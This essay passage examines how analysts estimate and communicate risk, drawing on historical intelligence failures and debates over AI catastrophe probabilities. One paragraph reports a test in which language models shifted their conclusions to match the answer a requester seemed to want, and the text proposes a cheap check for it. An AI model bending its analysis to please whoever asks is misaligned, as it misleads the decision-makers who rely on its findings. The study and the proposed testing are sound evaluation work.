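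Building a network usually takes considerable training. *BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes an online system that lets a group without this training build one together. The system teaches the basics in short courses and guides the group through each stage. It uses a version of the Delphi process, in which people typically give their own views, see what others think and then revise. It can also help explain the finished network in a written report.

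Nicholson and Korb report that in the first experiments with BARD, the network-building software helped people solve problems, reason and work together. Nicole Cruz and colleagues reported in 2020 that beginners using BARD found correct answers to complex problems more often than people who had received only general training in probability.

This result is more encouraging than anything in the tests of Heuer's method, but the problem had a known answer, so success shows mainly that the software helps people combine the probabilities they already have. Nobody can look up the chance that an AI model would help hackers enter a control system, so experts have to estimate it. If their estimates are wrong, a network that combines them correctly can still give a wrong answer.

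### Can AI models do the analysis?

Only one of the 25 analysts who used Heuer's method applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. An AI model could presumably apply it much more consistently, and could compare thousands of documents with each hypothesis. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool of this kind. In one demonstration, an analyst writes two competing judgements about the next five years, and the system helps check both against a collection of documents. The evaluation used such demonstrations and expert feedback, so it can show whether analysts might find the tool useful, but not whether the tool makes their judgements more accurate.

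AI assistance may also introduce a new kind of bias. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports a test of 14 leading language models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion when the request was neutral were often the most likely to change it when pressed for a particular answer. If a minister's office asked a very capable model to "assess the growing danger to the grid", the model might find the danger that the office seemed to expect.

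Newer models may be less swayed by the wording of a request, and an agency can test this for little money. It could give a model the same evidence three times, once with a neutral request, once with a hint that the danger is serious and once with a hint that people have exaggerated it. If the model's ratings of the evidence changed with the request, the agency would know not to rely on them. An agency that chose a model by its score on ordinary ability tests would not detect this problem.

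### What readers take from a story and a number

Even an accurate explanation may mislead its reader. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) gave people fictional intelligence reports about possible terrorist attacks. The reports contained a narrative summary of the evidence and numerical estimates of the likelihood and harm. In one experiment, the stated likelihood was either 5% or 20%.

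Participants found reports with numbers more useful than reports with only a narrative. But the narrative had more influence than the stated likelihood on how likely and how risky they thought the attack was. They seem to have treated the narrative as further evidence about the probability, although the analyst had presumably already taken that evidence into account when estimating it.

The effect depended on *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers. More numerate readers relied more on the stated likelihood, and less numerate readers relied more on the narrative. After reading the same report on the grid attack, one official might therefore remember the 12%, while another might remember hackers opening the circuit breakers and think an attack much more likely than that.

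Dieckmann's results suggest that putting a number beside a causal model won't give every reader the benefits of both. He studied how people perceived the forecasts, so the results don't show that the less numerate readers would make worse decisions. He also didn't compare an ordinary narrative with a causal model that gives a probability for each step and sets out a rival explanation.

Duke found that people took better account of analysts' confidence when they read the reason for it, which is the best evidence that explanations help readers. Duke's explanations dealt with the weaknesses in a judgement, while a threat narrative mostly describes how the harm could happen. An analyst could reasonably spend fewer sentences on the hackers' methods and more on why the estimate is 12% rather than 2% or 40%.

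### When detail makes a story more convincing

Each event an analyst adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, unless the event is certain to happen, but it may also make the story more believable to a reader. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*.

In July 1982, they tested it on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional forecasters or planners. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The second forecast can't be more likely, because it requires an invasion as well as the break in relations. But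 the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it.

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves, and a good causal model does the same for a minister. Someone who had never considered an invasion might be right to raise their estimate of a break after reading about one. The mistake is to apply the higher estimate to an invasion followed by a break, when it should apply to a break from any cause.

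The estimates were also about as small as many forecasts of AI catastrophe, such as the experts' 0.3% for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. If one plausible detail can more than triple a professional's estimate of a probability this small, two reports may give 0.1% and 0.5% because they describe the danger differently.

Splitting an event into parts can inflate its probability too. Mandel and colleagues cite experiments in which students estimated the probability of a terrorist attack either as a whole or separately for al-Qaeda and other attackers. The separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. At that ratio, a 12% risk of a grid attack would become 29% if analysts estimated attacks by states and by other groups separately and added the results.

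The same thing happened in the tribe experiment. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to between 95% and 98% on average. When they judged the four tribes one by one, the total was more than 150%.

### The branches nobody misses

Dividing a danger into parts has the opposite effect if the analyst leaves some parts out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways in which a system can fail. Their tree of reasons why a car might not start had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be responsible.

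Those who saw the complete tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have given that category about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. They mostly divided the missing probability among the causes they could see. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

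So an analyst can't make an incomplete causal model safe by adding a line for "other routes". If a briefing on the grid left out attacks through a supplier's software, an official would probably overestimate how much protecting the office network would help. Readers of RAND's study of human extinction may likewise give too little weight to the threats it did not examine.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce these mistakes. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people answered questions about a health survey. When they estimated percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made this mistake. An analyst could ask experts to imagine 1,000 three-year periods like the next one and estimate how many would contain a blackout,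 and how many of those blackouts would follow the story in the briefing.

Mandel and colleagues showed that making the probabilities of rival explanations add up to 100% also worked, but it can't add an explanation that nobody listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly to consider how much the tree had left out, and this helped only partly.

A stronger check might be to have one team estimate the chance of a blackout from any cause involving AI, without seeing the causal model, while another team estimates each route separately. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on a real policy question. If the first team estimated 12% and the second team's routes added up to 25%, the second team might have overestimated the risk because it had considered each route in detail, or the first might have overlooked a route. The gap would give the teams a reason to find out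 which had happened before the minister saw either estimate.

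## What past intelligence failures show about wording and assumptions

Some intelligence assessments fail because readers misunderstand the words. Others fail because the analysts' assumptions are wrong, and then clearer wording only conveys the mistake better. A few are clear and correct, but the people who receive them don't believe them or don't act.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

A phrase at the end of a long memo misled President Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs. On 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out 17 conclusions about a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad. Only the last gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Earlier in the list, the Chiefs wrote that the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight,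 and the exiles' rifle companies had not practised landing from the sea.

The memo already contained much of a causal model, but its readers remembered the words "fair chance". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently they interpreted the phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote the memo, meant "fair" as a warning, like a C on a school report. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, read it that way too. But the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission", and supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, went further and wrote that the exiles had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, according to the A-Mark Foundation. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a more recent workshop in which participants interpreted "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%.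 Their median was 60%, twice the 30% that Gray later said the Chiefs had in mind.

The Chiefs also used the phrase for two different events. In an annex, they said the exiles had "a fair chance" of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a government and inspire uprisings. That is easier than overthrowing Castro, so the two probabilities should have differed.

A number would probably have helped Kennedy, who wondered afterwards why nobody had warned him that the invasion might fail, but it might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara knew the Chiefs thought success was unlikely and still considered the plan the best opportunity the United States would get. Gray's 30% figure is also uncertain, because he gave it in an interview some fifteen years later, when he had good reason to remember being pessimistic.

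The number would soon have been out of date as well. Under the February plan, exiles who lost the beachhead would retreat into nearby mountains and join the guerrillas there. In April they landed at the Bay of Pigs, where swamps lay between them and the mountains. A reader who knew only "30%" could not have worked out how this changed the odds. If the Chiefs had written that the exiles had a 75% chance of holding the beachhead, and that an uprising had a 40% chance of following if they did, the overall chance would still have been 30%, but Kennedy could have asked how the new site affected the first figure and what evidence the CIA had for the second.

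The CIA's inspector general blamed the agency for poor planning and for not telling the president that success had become doubtful (Kirkpatrick, 1961, *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*). But he did not judge the actions of anyone outside the agency, so his inquiry could not settle how much the Chiefs' wording mattered. According to a later CIA history, the directorate that had run the operation wrote a formal rebuttal.

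### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

Eighteen months later, American analysts made a much clearer judgement about Cuba and were wrong. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962), an estimate dated 19 September, concluded that the Soviet Union was sending arms mainly to protect Castro's government. The analysts thought that missiles able to reach the United States would give the Soviets a military advantage, but that placing them in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" because the risk was so great. Officials correctly understood that the analysts thought a missile deployment unlikely, but on 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

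Sherman Kent, whose board had produced the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). In the six months before the photographs, observers had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information from Cuba. The CIA's inspector general found eight that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have alerted analysts, but none had arrived by 19 September. Analysts also had reason to distrust the observers' reports, because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved them wrong.

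Kent rejected two safer ways to write the estimate. A list of things the Soviet Union "might" do would be useless to planners. A worst-case estimate would protect the analyst from blame, but readers would either stop listening or make a drastically wrong decision out of fear. Both points apply to warnings about AI.

Kent's explanation of the error is less convincing as a defence. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. The analysts judged correctly that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, then assumed Soviet leaders knew this. Kent took Khrushchev's forced withdrawal of the missiles as a partial vindication, but the board's job was to forecast what Soviet leaders would do, including their mistakes.

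Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Soviet leaders understood the American mood, in which case they had a 1% chance of sending missiles. If they misjudged it, the chance was 50%. The overall probability is:

(0.90 × 1%) + (0.10 × 50%) = 5.9%

About 85% of the danger comes from the case that Kent's analysts set aside. An analyst who dismisses a risk because no sensible company would release an AI model it couldn't control is making the same assumption, that decision-makers will act sensibly.

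The day after the estimate, John McCone, the director of the CIA, cabled from abroad to ask his staff to reconsider its conclusion on missiles. CIA's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, which seems to be his reply despite its title, suggests that an offensive base would give the Soviet Union a strong bargaining position elsewhere, so its leaders might take an unexpected risk. McCone's cable contained no probability or test, but his explanation and the estimate's implied different things about what would appear in Cuba. The agencies could have used a list of those differences to decide what to photograph.

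It might also have helped McCone argue for more flights. For about five weeks before 14 October, the American government restricted flights over Cuba because it feared losing a plane. Treating the missiles as a serious hypothesis could plausibly have led to their discovery a week or two earlier. Kent doubted that a revised estimate in early October would have made the government act, and he may be right if only the text had changed. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, points out that knowing about mental traps isn't enough, since Kent's own article described many of them.

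### Israel, 1973

On 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Israeli military intelligence still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low", according to the Agranat Commission's official inquiry (1974). David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, told the Commission that he and his colleagues read "slim chances" as "will not happen", as reported in Ynet's *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public*.

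Elazar said he had been less sure than the intelligence chief, Eli Zeira. When reports of a possible war arrived that spring, Elazar agreed that the probability was low but thought it was the highest since 1967, and he overspent his budget by 60 million to get the army ready. Both men called the probability "low", although one might have meant 1% and the other 15%.

But if Zeira had written a number, it would probably have been tiny. In December 1972, he had put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Ministers would have understood a figure like 1%, but it would have misinformed them just as badly.

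The Commission blamed the theory behind the estimate, which Israelis called "the conception". It had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The theory ruled out a major attack by either country as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft. But Egypt needed them only for a decisive victory. President Sadat could also start a war to win back a little territory, and Elazar testified that he had described this possibility before the war. Analysts don't seem to have tested it as a rival hypothesis.

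Instead, they interpreted each new report to fit the conception. They thought the Egyptian troops along the canal were on an exercise and the Syrian troops were there for defence. Zeira told the Commission that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time will treat it as a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. That was understandable, but an attack disguised as an exercise would look much the same.

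The Commission thought the unprecedented size of the forces should have counted for more. An even better clue came on the night of 4 October, when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which is hard to explain if the troops were only training. If an analyst had started with a 2% chance of war and thought such an evacuation 20 times as likely before a war as before an exercise, Bayes' rule would have raised the estimate to 29%. To keep calling the chance of war "lower than low", the analyst would have had to explain why the evacuation didn't matter.

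The political leaders saw little of this argument. Military intelligence was the only body that assessed intelligence for the government. At least four senior intelligence officers had urged more preparation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. One officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack (Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*). Zvi Zamir, who headed Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, testified that officials had disagreed about whether they were seeing a war or an exercise. They didn't tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, because they didn't want to give her "an incomplete report", according to Israel National News.

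A page setting out the disagreement, with the evidence for each explanation, might well have changed Meir's decision, even if it had reached her only a day or two before the attack. She quickly ordered a full mobilisation when a definite warning came early on the morning of the attack.

The army had also relied on Zeira's promise that he could always warn of an all-out attack in time to call up the reserves. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for this promise. Because of it, the army had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with its regular forces alone. The Commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and a much larger one on 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. In other words, a low probability of war did not justify waiting when the danger was so great. The Commission called for the removal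 of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy, but found that the defence minister had no duty to do more than his generals advised.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion in 2003, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Three inquiries examined why the intelligence had been wrong: the Senate Intelligence Committee's report and the British review led by Lord Butler, both in July 2004, and an American presidential commission in 2005. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared them in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). The inquiries describe three separate faults.

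Some caveats never reached the public. The classified estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full programme to build nuclear weapons. The agencies cut phrases such as "we judge" from the published version and didn't name those that disagreed. The Senate committee concluded that this misrepresented their judgements. Butler similarly found that the British government's public dossier left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. The governments could have avoided this failure of wording by publishing the agencies' levels of confidence. But officials who read the classified estimate, with its caveats, still read that Iraq had the weapons.

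The second fault was what the Senate committee called "layering", building one assessment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty. For example, analysts saw tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons, and concluded from this that it had started making them again. If each of three inferences is 80% likely when the ones before it are right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. Writing the steps out would have shown how weak the conclusion was. The 2005 commission complained that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

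The third fault was that analysts never seriously considered another explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour. He had got rid of his stockpiles but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have them. Analysts took his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and assumed this was also why they lacked direct evidence, so hardly any discovery could have counted against their theory. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that organisations tend to focus on one dominant line of analysis and exclude the alternatives.

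Some scholars put more blame on politics. According to FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), policymakers who need intelligence to win a public debate push analysts towards firmer conclusions than the data support, which agencies are then reluctant to revisit. But the 2005 commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the judgements on weapons, and Wirtz points out that the agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to al-Qaeda. Still, if FPRI's account is right, a better format would have helped little, because officials would have pressed analysts to remove the doubt from it too.

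### Would better analysis have stopped the war?

Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that correcting the analysts' mistakes would have made "the intelligence judgments less certain", but not fundamentally different. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable to think that he still had something to hide. Careful analysts who considered that he might be bluffing might have lowered their confidence from 95% to 70%, but probably not to 20%.

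This would still have been an improvement. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, called the case a "slam dunk", and Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book, argues that the real failure was this certainty, which gave policymakers little reason to pause. But 70% might have been enough for President Bush. President Obama later approved the raid on bin Laden's compound when he thought the odds were about even. Jervis also says that presidents rarely want to hear analysts' doubts, because they need intelligence to sell their policies to the public and to reassure themselves (The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*).

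Jervis is probably right about the weapons. But the danger to the United States depended both on whether Iraq had them and on whether Saddam would use them or give them to terrorists. The agencies thought he was unlikely to do either unless the United States invaded. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) reports that the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar therefore argues that the estimate, read in full, supported the case against war.

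Suppose there was a 90% chance that Iraq had the weapons and a 2% chance that, if it did, Saddam would use them against Americans without being invaded. The risk of an attack would be 1.8%. Cutting the first figure to 60%, as better analysis might have done, would lower the risk to 1.2%. But if the first figure stayed at 90% and an invasion raised the second to 20%, the risk would be 18%. So the most useful number for the decision was the chance that Saddam would use the weapons, which hardly anybody discussed. These figures are invented, and they leave out the nuclear weapon that Iraq might have built later, which worried many supporters of the war more than the weapons it might already have had.

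A later CIA review found the same pattern more widely. Policymakers were receptive to the mistaken technical analysis of Iraq's weapons but seem to have paid little attention to the accurate analysis of Iraqi politics and culture after Saddam. Better wording in the chapters on weapons would not have made policymakers read the chapters on politics and culture.

### Ukraine, 2022

From the autumn of 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They shared an unusual amount of secret intelligence with allies and made some of it public, including a Russian plan for an attack with up to 175,000 troops. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

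French and German officials had also seen the troops gathering, but many doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought Russia had other options. French intelligence was right about the cost but, like Kent's board in 1962, assumed that a foreign leader would not make a terrible mistake.

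The Americans made nearly the opposite error. They forecast the invasion correctly but expected Kyiv to fall within days. Their mistaken assumption that Russia would win easily may even have helped them conclude, correctly, that Putin would attack.

In January 2022, the White House called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "imminent", and President Zelensky complained that such talk was causing panic. On 2 February, the press secretary said the White House had stopped using the word because it suggested that Putin had already decided to invade. Officials could have avoided giving that impression by saying that Russia was able to attack within days and, separately, how likely they thought an attack was.

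A number would probably not have persuaded the French, because "80%" would not have explained why Putin would start a war so damaging to Russia. A causal account of his reasons might have been more persuasive, if the Americans could have revealed how they knew them. After Iraq, allies were also wary of confident American intelligence. Zelensky told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that announcing the warnings in full would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month as people and money left. He may have understood the warning and still thought that repeating it would do more harm than good.

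### Limits of the lessons

The table gives a rough verdict on each case.

| Case | Main failure | Would a number have helped? | Would tested explanations have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Wording | Probably, at least with Kennedy | Partly; readers overlooked the conditions already in the memo |
| Cuba, 1962 | Assumptions | Very little | Possibly, by showing what to photograph |
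| Israel, 1973 | Assumptions, and dissent that never reached the prime minister | Very little, since it would have been near zero | Probably |
| Iraq, 2002 | Assumptions, with lost caveats and selective reading | It might have shown some doubt | They would have lowered certainty, but perhaps not stopped the war |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Reception in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv | Very little | Perhaps, if they had explained Putin's reasons |

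These five famous cases are a poor sample for concluding that assumptions should be tested before words are chosen, because nobody holds an inquiry when an untested assumption turns out to be right. Kent points out that his colleagues had correctly forecast foreign governments' actions in hundreds of cases by assuming that leaders act sensibly. Zeira's officers had also been right to treat the earlier build-ups as drills.

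Good analysts will also be surprised fairly often. In Kent's time, the agencies produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year. If each estimate gave one event a 5% chance, and the analysts were perfectly calibrated, about three of those events would happen every year. Investigators looking into any of them could find neglected reports and an overconfident sentence, because they would already know which reports mattered.

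It is hard to solve this problem in national security by comparing many forecasts, including the successful ones. Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and the most important judgements are often secret. The same difficulties apply to AI catastrophe, for which there are even fewer past cases.

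Lessons from one failure can also contribute to the next. Western agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Butler thought British analysts later overreacted to such errors, so worst-case estimates without their caveats risked becoming the accepted view. The 2003 mistake about Iraq then made some European officials doubt a correct warning about Ukraine. Taking every build-up seriously because of 1973 would soon exhaust a government's reserves, but the government might ignore a sound warning about AI if the only lesson it took from Iraq was to distrust alarming intelligence.

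### A call for imagination, 25 years after September 11

The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a failure of imagination. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (31 August 2026) applied the idea to AI. It quotes Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who testified that AI presents a similar challenge because the technology is advancing faster than institutions are adapting. The Committee warned that the country must not lose its "capacity to imagine and prepare for the worst".

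One of its 20 recommendations concerns "black swan" risks from AI. The term usually means an event that nobody expected, but the Committee describes this danger quite clearly. It says advanced models have "the possibility" of making it significantly easier for terrorists to carry out more destructive attacks, for example by building a biological weapon. AI companies try to stop their models from helping, but the Committee thinks such misuse is hard to control fully. It doesn't give a probability, in numbers or words, or explain the steps between asking a model for help and releasing a pathogen.

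It also doesn't propose a specific way to prevent such an attack. It says there is "no single approach" and that agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep AI tools away from terrorists. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) calls the measure the country should take "a mystery". The recommendation is more definite about the agencies' own use of AI, saying they should invest in secure tools for collection, analysis and warning, with rigorous testing and human oversight. These tools might help analysts notice an attack in preparation, but the Committee doesn't say what they should look for. It is much more precise on other subjects. For example, it wants foreign travellers to pass control booths on both arrival and departure, so that the government knows who has left.

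Elsewhere in its review, the House Intelligence Committee describes better methods. It cites the 9/11 commission's advice to make imagination routine, with teams that argue the enemy's side and sets of indicators for possible attacks. It also recommends that agencies study when and why they were right, as well as their failures. They should ask whether evidence existed that could have disproved a theory, and whether the same reports would have led to a different conclusion about another country. The first question could have helped Israeli analysts in 1973, and the second might have helped with Iraq.

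The Committee did not direct anyone to apply these methods to AI. It could have asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to write out the steps of an AI-assisted biological attack, choose indicators for each step and decide in advance what response each indicator would trigger. Many indicators would have to come from AI companies' own tests because, as Buchanan told the Committee, the most important data about AI come from outside government. The review recommends sharing more threat information with private companies, but it doesn't specify which test results companies should give the government in return.

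## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe reliable enough for policy?

If a government asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the answer would depend heavily on whom it asked. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the Institute's graph.

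In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe. They don't object to researchers or companies using the forecasts, but a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. If it banned open-weight models because of a 10% risk of extinction, developers could reasonably ask where the 10% came from.

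### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

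Even plenty of data may not help if the disaster is much larger than any on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a 3-in-a-billion chance over 50 years. If the trend curved slightly downwards beyond the deadliest attacks so far, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

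The forecaster's second option is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison can't be used to estimate whether people could control such an AI.

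The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters in the tournament gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. For example, AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

The wording of the question can also change the answer enormously. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate for the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then gave people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. These people weren't experts, but a minister who commissioned a public survey could get either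 answer by choosing the wording.

These objections are much weaker for the grid attack than for extinction, because analysts have incident data for some of its steps.

### Whether a good record helps

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still have a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and that mistakes about rare events barely affect ordinary forecasting scores.

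They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to a one-in-a-million danger. The first is clearly better, but we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that he would have the better Brier score.

This greatly exaggerates how hard it is to find the mistake. The trillion is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck hide a tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough. Looking only at the rare events would be quicker still. Suppose the second forecaster gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happened. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about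 5%, so her estimates were probably too high. The stronger objection is that 300 rare events of other kinds still wouldn't show whether she was right about AI.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. This gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Experts generally think the danger is higher if progress is fast, so both groups may have underestimated the danger too, but 38 questions can't show by how much.

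Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite error, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, though hard to measure. They also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because some rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is the right probability for calculating an expected loss.

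### The forecasters' replies

Forecasters reply that a minister who refuses to use a number still has to make a decision. Their argument, which titotal, a sceptic of these estimates, traces to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that using a made-up number may be better than deciding arbitrarily.

As with the $300 million testing programme, deciding whether to fund a safety programme implies a judgement about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion programme would reduce the probability of a $100 trillion AI catastrophe by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if that probability is above 0.01%, so a minister who rejects it as a waste of money has in effect judged the probability to be lower.

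The 2024 essay also contains implicit probabilities. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a threshold near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a probability judgement about an event with no reference class, as a commenter on the essay pointed out in different words.

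But the forecasters' reply depends on the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. A minister might believe that the risk is 5% and still reject the programme because she thinks it would achieve nothing or make matters worse. Her decision would then imply a judgement about the programme's effect, not about the size of the risk.

A second reply is that many decisions don't need an accurate number. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses of probabilities. Calculating the expected benefit of a policy requires an accurate estimate. Deciding which of two dangers to address first may require only knowing which is more likely. Getting groups to cooperate may require only a lower or upper limit that they all accept. If every expert agreed that the risk was at least 0.01%, the $1 billion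 programme would be worth its cost, and nobody would need to settle whether the risk was 0.1% or 25%. But some of the superforecasters gave estimates so close to zero that they might not accept even this limit.

Rowe and Beard also think officials misread wide ranges. One study put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001% and 7%. A possible 7% a year is a good reason to find out more, but an official may conclude from the range that nobody knows anything and move on to another subject. Rowe and Beard concede that a wrong or overconfident number can lead to a worse outcome than no number.

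### Policies for an unknown risk

Narayanan and Kapoor say more about what governments should do without a probability in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a takeover by AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always either going to hit or miss, and further measurements showed which.

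The asteroid is an awkward example for them, because the 2% estimate of its chance of hitting Earth was useful until astronomers revised it. It was a good reason to keep observing YR4. If astronomers had been unable to determine whether it would hit before the last launch date for a deflection mission, governments would have had to decide on the basis of the 2%. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the idea that governments can put speculative risks in a separate category and give them lower priority.

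Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether or not AI turns out to be an extraordinary danger, so a minister can act on them without settling the argument about extinction. These policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and more research on risks. Keeping spare electrical transformers would also qualify, since they are useful after a storm as well as a cyberattack.

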